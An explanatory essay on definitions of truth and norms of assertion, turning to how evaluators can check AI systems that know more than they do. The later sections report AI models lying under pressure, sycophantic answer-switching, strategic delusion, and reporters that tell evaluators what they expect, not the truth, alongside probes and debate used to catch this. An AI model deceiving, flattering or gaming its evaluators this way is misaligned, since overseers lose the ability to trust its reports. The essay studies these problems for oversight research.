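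The definition also gives strange results for undecided questions. Let S be "Galileo had an even number of hairs when he was sentenced".

1. The evidence favours neither S nor its denial, so neither is reasonable to state.
2. By the definition, neither is true.
3. In the minimal sense of truth, "S" is true if and only if S. Since "S" is not true, the number was not even.
4. For the same reason, since the denial of S is not true, it is not the case that the number was not even.
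5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other.

A defender could give up the minimal sense for undecided questions, as Dewey in effect did. It would then be a mistake to say "One of these answers is true, but we don't know which" whenever the evidence is balanced. That is hard to accept when the answer is already affecting people. In March 2020, the evidence on whether COVID-19 was airborne was still unsettled, but people were already catching the virus by one route or another.

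The last argument concerns what happens when we join claims together. Suppose an encyclopedia contains 100 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true.

1. A claim that is 99% likely to be true is reasonable, so by the definition each of the 100 claims is true.
2. If all 100 claims are true, then the long claim that joins them with "and" is true.
3. The probability of the long claim is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so it is not reasonable.
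4. By the definition, the long claim is therefore not true, which contradicts step 2.

Requiring a higher probability for each claim only delays the problem. If each claim has to be 99.99% likely, the joint probability falls below a half after about 7,000 claims, and a large encyclopedia contains far more. A defender could require certainty, but then hardly anything would count as true.

None of this is a problem for a rule about what to say. An editor can reasonably print every entry and also reasonably warn readers that the book must contain some mistakes. (The logician David Makinson described an author in this position in 1965.) This is consistent because each entry can be reasonable to print even when it would be unreasonable to claim that the whole book is correct. But the entries and the warning can't all be true, because if every entry is true, the book contains no mistakes.

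### Ptolemy, Copernicus and truth at a time

One repair is to add a date and call a claim true-in-1800 or true-in-1892, according to the evidence of that year. The claim that Jupiter has four moons can then be true-in-1800 and false-in-1892 without contradiction, much as "It is raining" can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday.

Astronomers in different centuries often disagree, unlike people who talk about the weather on different days. In the second century, Ptolemy held that the Sun goes round the Earth, and in 1543 Copernicus held that the Earth goes round the Sun. Suppose that each had good evidence for his view, which is generous to Copernicus. If each claimed only that his system was reasonable on the evidence of his own time, both were right and had nothing to argue about, yet Copernicus thought Ptolemy was wrong.

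The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on pragmatic theories describes a more general version of this argument by the philosopher Huw Price. In his version, a community has only two rules for speakers: say only what you believe, and say only what you have enough evidence for. Two members who sincerely contradict each other could both be following these rules. Their differences would "simply slide past one another" unless there were a third rule that at least one of them must be breaking. Price thinks the idea of truth supplies that rule and gives people a reason to settle their disagreements.

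A relativist could reply that Ptolemy and Copernicus still contradict each other, because no single body of evidence could make both systems reasonable. But the relativist still could not say that Ptolemy was mistaken. Copernicus would have to say that Ptolemy's system was true when Ptolemy wrote it and later stopped being true, even though the planets kept moving as before.

If meeting the standards of their time made successful past theories true, the pessimistic induction would also fail, and science would have an almost perfect record. Any account of scientific error needs a standard of truth separate from justification. Sher (2017), in *Truth and Scientific Change*, treats truth as such a standard because people who build theories want to know what the world is like.

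### Ideal evidence and Fitch's paradox

Peirce's, Putnam's and Wright's definitions avoid the stability argument by counting evidence that people don't yet have. For the same reason, evaluators can't use them to reach a verdict today. The definitions are also hard to apply in principle. To tell whether conditions are ideal, we would have to either compare our view of the world with the world itself, which Putnam thought impossible, or judge the conditions by our present theories, which is circular.

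There is also a logical problem. If a true statement is one that somebody could justify in good enough conditions, it seems that every truth must be knowable. In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a proof that this has an absurd consequence. The proof came from an anonymous referee's report of 1945, whose author was identified sixty years later as Alonzo Church. *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents the proof. Here K*p* means "somebody at some time knows that *p*", ◇ means "it is possible that", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

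1. Suppose that every truth is knowable: for every *p*, if *p* then ◇K*p*.
2. Suppose also that there is a truth *q* that nobody ever knows: *q* ∧ ¬K*q*. (For example, *q* could be the right answer about Galileo's hairs.)
3. Line 2 is itself a truth, so by line 1 somebody could know it: ◇K(*q* ∧ ¬K*q*).
4. Imagine that somebody does know it. A person who knows two things together knows each of them, so K*q* ∧ K¬K*q*.
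5. People can know only what is true, so K¬K*q* implies ¬K*q*. But line 4 also includes K*q*, which is a contradiction.
6. So nobody could know it: ¬◇K(*q* ∧ ¬K*q*). This contradicts line 3.

Lines 1 and 2 therefore cannot both be right. If every truth is knowable, then every truth, including the number of hairs on Galileo's head, is actually known by somebody at some time.

The hair count alone causes no trouble, since somebody could have counted. The problem is a longer truth, for example that the number was even and that nobody ever knows this. Anyone who counted the hairs would make the second half false. A similar example works against the simple definition. In 1800 it was true that Jupiter had a fifth moon and that nobody had any good evidence for it, but nobody in 1800 could have had good evidence for both claims together.

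Timothy Williamson pointed out in 1982 that defenders could escape Fitch's conclusion by adopting intuitionistic logic, in which "it is not the case that not-*p*" does not imply *p*. They would then have to accept that no truth is unknown, but not that every truth is known. However, the same logic leads from line 1 to the result that if nobody ever knows *p*, then *p* is false. That may be acceptable in mathematics, where some philosophers think truth consists in having a proof, but it is much less plausible for claims about hairs. The philosopher Jc Beall has suggested a more drastic escape, which is to adopt a logic that allows some contradictions.

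Putnam and Wright could also object that they wrote about justification, not knowledge, and that people can be justified in believing something false. Line 5 then fails as it stands. But somebody would still have to rationally believe both *q* and that nobody ever rationally believes *q*, which is hardly coherent. The encyclopedia reports no agreement on whether or where the proof goes wrong.

Putnam eventually gave up his definition for other reasons. *Putnam's Conception of Truth* (Dell'Utri, 2016) dates the change to a conference at St Andrews in November 1990, where Putnam renounced the view in a reply to Simon Blackburn. He later accepted that some truths may be impossible for anyone to recognise. His example was "There are no intelligent extraterrestrials in the Universe", which could be true even if nobody could ever establish it.

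### Rules for asserting things

As a definition of truth, then, reasonable correctness on current evidence fails, and the repairs that make it more plausible also make it unusable. It could still be a good rule for speakers, which is how Evans and colleagues use it. Philosophers have a separate debate about what rule governs assertion, and three of the main candidates are:

- **The truth norm.** One ought not to assert something unless it is true. *No Norm of Assertion* attributes this version to Weiner and Whiting.
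- **The knowledge norm.** One must assert something only if one knows it. Williamson is its best-known defender.
- **The reasonable-to-believe norm.** One should assert something only if it is reasonable for one to believe it. Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, proposed this as a replacement for the knowledge norm.

The norms differ on the 1800 astronomer's statement that "Jupiter has exactly four moons". It was false, so it broke the truth norm. It also broke the knowledge norm, because nobody can know something false. But it satisfied Lackey's norm, if we grant that the evidence was good enough for "exactly".

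Lackey argues that people can assert things they don't know without deserving criticism in any relevant sense, and concludes that the rule cannot require knowledge. Defenders of the other two norms reply that a person can break a rule and have a good excuse. A shopkeeper who unknowingly gives a customer a forged banknote has done something shopkeepers shouldn't do, but doesn't deserve punishment. Both sides agree that the astronomer was blameless but disagree about whether the mistake still broke the rule.

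Ordinary conversation provides some good evidence for the knowledge norm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* notes that "How do you know?" is a fair reply to an assertion, even when the speaker never claimed to know anything. A speaker who then answers "I think so" has retreated to a weaker claim. Williamson also gives the example of a lottery with a million tickets. It seems wrong to tell a ticket holder flatly "Your ticket didn't win" before hearing the result, although the statement is almost certainly true. This suggests that a high probability is not always enough for a flat assertion, which is a difficulty for any rule based on a probability threshold.

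Turri writes that "we already know" that knowledge is the norm of assertion, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* describes theories on which some contexts require knowledge and others only justified belief. *No Norm of Assertion* observes that Williamson gives little or no direct argument for his assumption that assertion has a rule of its own.

Developers and evaluators can choose a rule for AI systems based on what they want the rule to achieve, without waiting for this debate to end. The table compares the three norms with the two-stage test for negligent falsehoods. It also includes a second speaker in 1800, who guesses without evidence that Jupiter has at least five moons.

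| Rule | "Exactly four moons": false, but well supported | "At least five moons": true, but a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Truth norm | Broken, with a good excuse | Kept |
| Knowledge norm | Broken, with a good excuse | Broken |
| Reasonable-to-believe norm | Kept | Broken |
| Two-stage test, applied today | Kept | Kept |

The two-stage test is the most lenient of the four, which makes sense for a rule that decides whom to penalise. It is less helpful as a guide for speakers, who can't aim to be cleared by evidence that doesn't exist yet. A system deciding what to say is better off following something like Lackey's norm.

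### Knowledge without truth

Some people would go further and drop truth from the definition of knowledge, at least for reasoners with limited time and information. For example, a guide might have led groups across a frozen lake every winter for twenty years. After weeks of hard frost, the guide says "I know the ice is safe to cross" and takes a group over without trouble. On the way back half an hour later, the ice breaks at a flaw that nobody could have been expected to find.

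Suppose a second guide makes the same checks and has the same evidence at another lake, where the ice has no flaw. On the usual definition, only the second guide knew that the ice was safe. But the difference between the lakes played no part in either guide's reasoning. If people say "I know" to let others rely on a claim without checking it further, both guides seem equally entitled to say it. On this view, knowledge is just well-justified belief, and it lasts until new evidence undermines it.

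The argument is right about decisions. The only way to follow the instruction "believe what is true" is to believe what the evidence supports, and a person who has to act now cannot wait for all the evidence. It would also be unfair to judge the two guides' conduct differently.

The argument is less convincing about knowledge. The same reasoning would show that "safe" means "apparently safe", because the two guides couldn't tell the difference there either, yet only one group was in danger. We also need to distinguish truth from justification to describe what happened on the first lake, where the guide had good reasons but was wrong. And if knowledge didn't require truth, one person could know the ice was safe while another, with different evidence, knew it wasn't. A third person who had to cross the lake would learn very little from hearing that both of them knew.

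Removing truth from the definition of knowledge would leave the minimal sense of "true" intact. People who favour the change generally accept this, and they still want to use truth to judge, over many cases, whether a way of forming beliefs is reliable.

### What people mean by "true"

The word "true" may not have a single meaning in everyday speech. In the 1930s the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss interviewed about 300 non-philosophers, who defined the word in a wide variety of ways. But people can often use a word well without being able to define it, so more recent researchers have asked them to judge particular cases.

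Reuter and Brun (2022), in *Empirical Studies on Truth and the Project of Re-engineering Truth*, gave 91 people one of two short stories. In one, a collector called Maria tells a friend that she has a certain Rolex in her safe. She bought it years ago and has no reason to doubt that it is there. When she opens the safe, she finds that a burglar has taken it. In the other, Robert says that Jill is at a party because she told him she would go, but Jill has changed her plans. Participants were asked whether Maria's or Robert's statement was true or false, and 57% of those who read about Maria and 60% of those who read about Robert chose "true".

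Reuter and Brun then reversed the stories for 94 other people, so that the speaker forgot the relevant evidence and happened to be right. Now 65% called Robert's answer true, but only 35% called Maria's true. Reuter and Brun concluded that "true" is ambiguous and can mean either that a statement fits the facts or that it fits the speaker's other beliefs.

People who called Maria's answer true may have meant only that she was honest. Reuter and Brun tested this with another 137 people, using only the original story about the watch. They asked one group directly whether the answer was true, and 71% said yes. They first asked a second group whether Maria had answered to the best of her knowledge, which gave people another way to credit her honesty, and 51% then said the answer was true. They asked a third group whether the answer was "correct", and 45% said yes. So honesty may explain some of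 the "true" answers, but probably not all of them. Some people explained their choice in words very close to the definition that failed above, such as "It was true based on the information she had at the time".

These experiments gave each person only one story, so they could not show whether the same person uses "true" in both ways. In *The Ambiguity of 'True' in English, German, and Chinese*, Reuter gave each person both a version of the party story and a story in which a student called Jennifer repeats a wrong chemical formula for sugar that her father told her.

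| Language | People | Party answer "true" | Sugar answer "true" | "True" for the party, "false" for sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| German | 80 | 51% | 13% | 43% |
| Mandarin | 79 | 72% | 30% | 47% |

In the English and German versions, the formula given as correct in the chemistry class is also wrong, but this doesn't affect whether Jennifer's answer was true. The Mandarin speakers all lived outside China, so they may not be typical. A second pair of stories in English, about a stolen laboratory device and the distance to a galaxy, gave a similar result.

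More than a third of the people in each group therefore called one well-meant false answer true and another false. Reuter suggests that the subject, the stakes or the reliability of the source could explain this. Tom is the best authority on whether he plans to go to a party, whereas Jennifer could have looked up the formula. If reliability explains the difference, many people were judging the answers by how reasonable they were.

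The design of the experiments limits what they show about truth. Reuter presents "It is true that Tom is at the party" as ambiguous, but the experiments asked whether Maria's *answer* was true, which invites people to judge how well she answered. Reuter and Brun deliberately avoided asking whether it was true that Jill was at the party, because readers already knew that she wasn't. Most people would presumably have said no to that question. If so, they use the minimal sense of truth when they talk about the party itself, and depart from it mainly when they judge a speaker's answer.

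Judgments of truth can also depend on influences that have little to do with facts or evidence. *Intuitive Theories of Truth* (2026), by Oktar, Handley-Miner and colleagues, reports no new experiment but describes one from 2023 in which people reached opposite verdicts on a statement depending on whether its source meant to inform or to deceive, even though they knew exactly how accurate the statement was. Oktar and colleagues suggest that people may avoid calling a deceptive statement true because they don't want to mislead others or lend credibility to a dishonest source. They recommend studying separately how people decide whether a statement could be true, whether it is true, and whether to assert it as true.

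Surveys like these can show how people are likely to understand a label, but they can't establish whether truth is the same as reasonable correctness, just as a survey couldn't have established how many moons Jupiter had. If a company advertises an AI system as giving "true answers", some customers will take this to mean that the answers fit the facts, and others that they fit the information the system had. Reuter and Brun advise avoiding the word where it could confuse people and stating both things instead. In Maria's case, that means saying that her answer fitted what she knew, but the watch was not in the safe.

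## When the AI knows more than its judges

Anyone can check Maria's answer by opening the safe. Evaluators check an AI's answers in similar ways, and this works as long as they understand the subject at least as well as the AI does. Evans and colleagues thought evaluators still had that understanding in almost every subject in 2021, when AI mostly made predictions more cheaply than people rather than more accurately. Even where a program was more accurate, as AlphaFold was at predicting protein shapes, scientists could test any single prediction in a laboratory. Evans and colleagues expected evaluators to lose their advantage one topic at a time, and in parts of mathematics they already have.

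### The evaluators' dilemma

Suppose a medical AI tells a hospital that two common drugs are dangerous together, and no doctor can tell whether it is right. If evaluators penalise claims like this, the AI will learn to keep quiet about anything they don't already know, and patients will lose the benefit of its knowledge. If evaluators assume such claims are correct, the AI can lie freely about any subject it knows better than they do.

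The two-stage test for negligent falsehoods doesn't help, because both of its scores come from the evaluators or from systems trained to predict the evaluators' judgements. Hedging helps a little, since the AI could say that it suspects a dangerous interaction but that no study has looked for one. But the hospital still has to decide whether to stop prescribing the drugs, and an AI rewarded in training for selling a rival drug would say the same thing.

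The simplest hope is that an AI trained to answer truthfully where people can check will also answer truthfully where they can't. Evans and colleagues call it very unclear whether this would happen. Evaluators could instead ask whether the AI believes what it says, or ask for evidence that non-experts can check, since both are easier to verify than truth.

### Asking what the AI believes

If evaluators could read an AI's beliefs, they could catch it lying about drugs without knowing anything about drugs. But a single answer is poor evidence of a belief. Some philosophers take a belief to be an internal state that represents the world in a certain way, and others take it to be a tendency to act as if something were true. On either view, a belief should affect more than one answer. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also give directions to Paris when asked the way to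 the French capital.

A rule requiring only honesty also leaves a loophole, because a system can satisfy it by coming to believe a convenient falsehood. Evans and colleagues call this strategic delusion. A system that sells hats might come to believe that they block all ultraviolet light if its training rewards that claim. This could happen by accident, or a developer could do it on purpose. The developer might even find a way to switch the false belief on for sales conversations and off afterwards.

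A system that acts on a false belief will normally make mistakes. This should limit strategic delusion in a system that has to test hats as well as sell them, but it won't do much in one that only sells them.

Evans and colleagues also note that a large AI system may have no single set of beliefs. A company spokesperson can sincerely repeat a claim that other staff know to be false, and we might still say that the company lied. A network of AI systems could similarly mislead people without any part being dishonest. Evans and colleagues conclude that certifying some systems as honest would be useful, but that a standard of truthfulness is also needed.

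### Lies under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty by comparing a model's statements under pressure with its answers when nothing is at stake. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, such as writing a press release. Other prompts ask about the same fact three times in neutral wording, with two further indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the neutral answers agree, they are treated as the model's belief. A statement under pressure that contradicts this belief counts as a lie, whether or not the belief is true, but refusals and evasions do not count as lies.

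Among the ten models in the paper's main list, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. These models are old now, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Across a set of 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). A benchmark that only compared answers with ground truth would have made the larger models look more honest because they knew more.

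The lie rate partly measures obedience. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six types of prompt, one of which is a request to produce disinformation and another a request to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. A ghostwriter who writes falsehoods at a client's request may be doing something wrong, but hasn't deceived the client. Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into the examples and did not check for it in the model.

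A bigger problem for evaluators who know less than the AI is that the method assumes a model is sincere when nobody is pressing it. If a model always told people what they expected to hear, its neutral answers would agree with each other perfectly, and the test would record them as beliefs.

### Looking for beliefs inside the model

A language model turns text into lists of numbers called activations, with one list for each word or word piece at each stage of its computation. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activations whether a statement is true. The usual probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights define a direction along which true and false statements separate. If a model's activations represented a statement as false while the model asserted it, evaluators would have good reason to suspect a lie.

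Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that most such probes rely on three mistaken assumptions. The first is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single line, which leaves no room for statements the model has learned nothing about. The second is that the last word of a sentence carries the whole signal. The third, and the most important for honesty, is that the researchers' labels match what the model has learned. For example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau may represent it as neither true nor false.

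They tested this on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using some 22,700 statements about where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean. Many of the statements, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", were about things that don't exist. The usual probes often confidently classified these as true or false. A probe that allowed a third answer, "neither", and used every word of the sentence did better, including on topics that weren't in its training data. Its directions for truth and falsehood were not opposites. Shifting a model's activations along the truth direction changed the probability of correct words more than that of random ones, which suggests that the model uses this information when it generates text.

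The third category helps evaluators distinguish lying from bluffing, which is making a claim the system has no view about. But the statements were all simple ones relating two things, and invented names are an imperfect way to test how a model handles what it doesn't know. It may react to a name like "Staakess" because the name looks odd.

A probe also has to catch kinds of lies its designers didn't think of. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, events in fiction and ethics. In their main model, Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. They then tested the probes on sycophantic lies. To produce these, they asked the model a science question, asked it again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer, and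 kept the cases where the model switched. The probes scored about 0.55 on these lies, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A probe trained on every kind of example together did well on all of them. The activations therefore contain a general signal, but researchers found it only by including examples of the lies they wanted to catch. They can collect some of these examples without knowing the right answers, since anyone can see a switch, but they can't do so for a kind of lie that nobody has imagined.

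Ying and colleagues also found that training a model to be a chat assistant made the problem worse. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the version of Llama-70B that had only learned to predict text, and 0.62 in the chat version.

### Lies and changes of mind

A model that switches its answer may have changed its belief. The opinion of someone with a doctorate in mathematics is evidence about a mathematical question, so some of the "sycophantic lies" could be reasonable updates, or at least sincere ones. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by leaving out prompts that offered new evidence.

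In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call similar behaviour brittle belief. They took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30, then added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. Answers held up better when the model also knew related facts. Among its perfectly consistent answers, accuracy under social pressure fell by 17.6 points for the 35% whose related facts it knew best, and by 28.8 points for the 35% whose related facts it knew worst.

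Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give this idea a precise definition. Take a statement P that the model believes, and every other statement *x* in the test that it doesn't disbelieve. The stability of P is

γ(P) = the share of these *x* for which Pr(P | *x*) > *t*,

where Pr(P | *x*) is the probability the model gives to P supposing that *x* is true, and *t* is the lowest probability it gives to anything it believes. If P stays above *t* for 88 out of 100 other statements, its stability is 0.88. A model might give the same probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo would then be less stable.

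Dies and colleagues used probes to estimate these probabilities in 12 models. In a typical model, stability averaged 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for the uses of drugs. They then challenged the models in conversation and compared beliefs that had started out equally probable. The less stable beliefs moved more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and topic.

Evaluators could use how stable a belief is to help decide whether a model's changed answer was a lie. If a model abandons a very stable belief as soon as a customer objects, it is more likely to be flattering the customer than to have changed its mind. But stability is a poor guide to truth. A model trained on the books of 1800 would probably hold a very stable belief that Jupiter has four moons, because the eclipse tables, encyclopedias and histories of astronomy would all support it. The model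 could report that belief honestly and still be wrong, and even a perfect lie detector would not catch the error.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Perhaps developers could train an AI to report what it knows, without having to read its beliefs. Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, described the main obstacle to this in 2021. They called the problem "eliciting latent knowledge". Latent knowledge is what the AI has worked out but its users can't see.

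Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains their main example. An AI guards a diamond with machinery too complicated for its owners to understand, so they judge its work by looking through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens, the owners will think it is safe. The AI may have tracked the theft in detail. The owners therefore add a "reporter", a part of the system that can read the AI's internal states, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They might end up with either of two reporters:

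- **A direct translator** finds out what the AI takes to have happened and puts it into human terms.
- **A human simulator** works out what a person looking through the camera would conclude, and says that.

Suppose the owners train the reporter on 10,000 questions and label every answer correctly. The translator and the simulator both score 100%, so even perfect labelling doesn't favour the translator. If the owners were fooled 50 times and labelled those answers wrongly, the translator would score 99.5%, while the simulator would reproduce their mistakes and still score 100%, so training would favour the simulator.

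Christiano and colleagues considered about a dozen remedies and found none entirely satisfactory. For example, a clever operator could stage thefts that fool everyone watching and label them with what she knows really happened. This would expose a reporter that simulated the people at the camera, but one that simulated the operator would pass and then go wrong once the AI came across a trick she hadn't thought of. Another remedy is to favour simple reporters, since looking up the diamond's position seems easier than imitating a human mind. But this could favour the wrong reporter if the AI models the vault atom by atom, because translating that into "the diamond is safe" might be harder than predicting what a person would think.

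### The impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument about the two reporters into a theorem. They represent the world as a diagram in which arrows show what influences what, including which facts the AI and its evaluator can observe. Somebody asks the AI about a fact Y, and it gives an answer D. Their main definitions are:

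- D is **truthful** if D = Y.
- D is **honest** if it is the AI's best guess, meaning that no other value of Y is more probable in the AI's own model of the world, given what it observes.
- An AI is an **evaluation simulator** if it always gives the answer that the evaluator would judge most likely to be true.
- An AI is **robustly capable** over a range of circumstances if it earns the highest expected reward possible in all of them.

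An honest answer in this sense can still be a negligent falsehood. If an AI assigns probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% to three diagnoses, its honest answer is the 40% one, which is probably wrong. The definition doesn't allow the answer "I'm not sure", so evaluators who applied the evidence standard would want the AI to also state its confidence.

Friedl and colleagues use a football referee to show how honesty differs from truthfulness. A referee whose assistants are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest mistake because the assistants gave wrong information. A referee who wrongly thinks that perfect assistants have taken bribes will also make honest mistakes, because of a bad model of the world. If neither problem arises, honest answers are true. More exactly, Friedl and colleagues prove that if an AI's observations always settle the answer, there is a level of capability above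 which its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. This is because a capable enough AI must have a nearly accurate model of the world, and in an accurate model the true answer would have a probability of 1. The condition on observations is demanding, and even the ablest astronomer in 1800 did not meet it for Jupiter's moons.

An AI rewarded for true answers does best by stating its honest best guess. This seems encouraging, but the rewards come from an evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, agreeing with those mistakes earns more reward than honesty, so every robustly capable AI is an evaluation simulator, meaning that it gives the answers it expects the evaluator to reward.

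The main theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances. The argument runs:

1. Consider two goals, giving the most probable answer and giving the answer the evaluator would endorse.
2. In training the evaluator is always right, so the same answers achieve both goals.
3. In some circumstances outside training the evaluator is wrong, and there the goals require different answers.
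4. An AI that pursues the evaluator's endorsement everywhere still earns full marks in training.
5. So if the training method is indifferent between AIs that earn full marks, it may produce this one.

Several simplifications limit the results. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which would be false if, for example, the AI represented atoms where the developers represented diamonds. They consider only questions about the value of a variable. Some of the results, though not the main theorem, also assume that the AI's answer doesn't change the other things its reward depends on. A chatbot that can persuade its evaluator to rate it favourably violates that assumption. Most of these simplifications make the problem easier than the real one, so relaxing them is unlikely to help the developers.

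But the theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that such training *may* produce an evaluation simulator, but not how likely that is. It also applies only if the training method is indifferent, which Friedl and colleagues define partly by what the developers know. Actual training methods favour some solutions over others, and nobody knows whether they favour honest reporters. If developers found that their method did, they would have good reason to trust the result, though the reward alone would not have guaranteed an honest reporter.

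The theorem also leaves room for methods that look inside the AI, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using such tools to give feedback in training. But probes can run into a similar ambiguity. A probe trained on correctly labelled statements may detect whether the model represents a statement as true or whether it predicts that people will call it true, since both fit the labels. To tell them apart, researchers need cases where they know that a model has learned something its labellers haven't. Friedl and colleagues recommend building models with hidden knowledge to test this.

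### Evidence that a weaker judge can check

Evaluators don't need to know what an AI believes if it can give them evidence they can check for themselves. Two mathematical results from 2026 show that this can work well, even when the AI contradicts what experts expect.

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. The problem is to place *n* points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2*n*. Erdős found that a grid with carefully chosen spacing does slightly better than any fixed multiple of *n*, and conjectured that nothing does much better, so the maximum would be *n*^(1+ε), with ε shrinking towards zero as *n* grows. The AI Track's *OpenAI Model Disproves Unit Distance Problem, Overturning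 80-Year Assumption* reports that many mathematicians believed him for nearly eighty years.

The model found arrangements with *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ stays the same however large *n* becomes. According to Summarised Essays' *An OpenAI Model Has Disproved a Central Conjecture in Discrete Geometry* (2026), the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The gain is small (for 10^100 points, *n*^0.014 is about 25), but any fixed δ above zero refutes the conjecture. The same article says that the outside mathematicians Noga Alon, Tim Gowers, Arul Shankar and Jacob Tsimerman verified the proof. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes Gowers calling the solution "a milestone in AI mathematics".

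The other result is much easier to check. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map is reversible near that point. The conjecture, as the mathematician Terence Tao states it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible and its inverse is a map of the same kind.

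In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the AI model Claude Fable. It takes (*x*, *y*, *z*) to (*u*, *v*, *w*), where

*u* = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*v* = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*w* = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the conjecture implies that the map is reversible. But the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it can't be reversed.

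Readers can check this with school arithmetic. At the second point, *xy* = −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2. Then:

- *u* = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- *v* = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- *w* = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The determinant takes longer by hand, but ordinary algebra software computes it at once. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* includes a few lines of code that do this. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also checks the map with Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

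It is harder to say what mathematicians had expected here. They had published many faulty proofs of the conjecture since Ott-Heinrich Keller posed it in 1939, so plenty of them evidently thought it was true, but there was never a settled consensus. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), the mathematician John D. Cook describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the announcement, what most mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied that the premise wasn't quite right, because nobody had found a counterexample. That had been correct until that week, and Claude may well have been reporting what it had learned in training. Cook got a false answer from a system that was honest but out of date, but the map itself would have convinced him no matter who had sent it.

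Neither result required anyone to trust an AI. It made no difference whether the model was honest or had beliefs, or whether its developer stood to gain from the publicity. Most of us still rely on the mathematicians who read the unit distance proof, and with a formal proof, somebody has to confirm that the statement the program checked is the one people care about. But people can examine these things without understanding how the AI works.

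Where such evidence exists, evaluators can use it to resolve the dilemma. An AI that stated "Erdős's unit distance conjecture is false" without an argument in April 2026 would have looked negligent, but the same statement is acceptable with the proof attached. Evans and colleagues want evaluators to let an AI system present evidence for its statements, and in cases like these, that evidence should outweigh any number of experts who expected the opposite.

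### Debate

Most questions can't be settled by a proof or counterexample, including whether two drugs are dangerous together and whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems debate such questions in front of a human judge. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, so that each system would do best by telling the truth.

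Suppose a company has made 1,048,576 payments, and two AI systems disagree about the total. The judge, who can't add up all the payments, asks each system to split its total into a figure for each half of the list. Since the totals differ, the systems must disagree about at least one half. The judge picks a half they disagree about and asks them to split it again. After 20 rounds a single payment remains, and the judge looks it up. With that one lookup, the judge finds a false claim about a million payments, which hearing either system alone would not have revealed.

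Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited computing time could settle every problem in a certain class. Computer scientists believe this class is much wider than the one the judge could settle by checking a single written proof. Real debaters are imperfect, and people can lose arguments in which they are right, so researchers have run experiments.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about short stories that the judges hadn't read. Each question had two possible answers, and the judges could see which of the debaters' quotations came from the story. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. When language models were the judges, debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76%.

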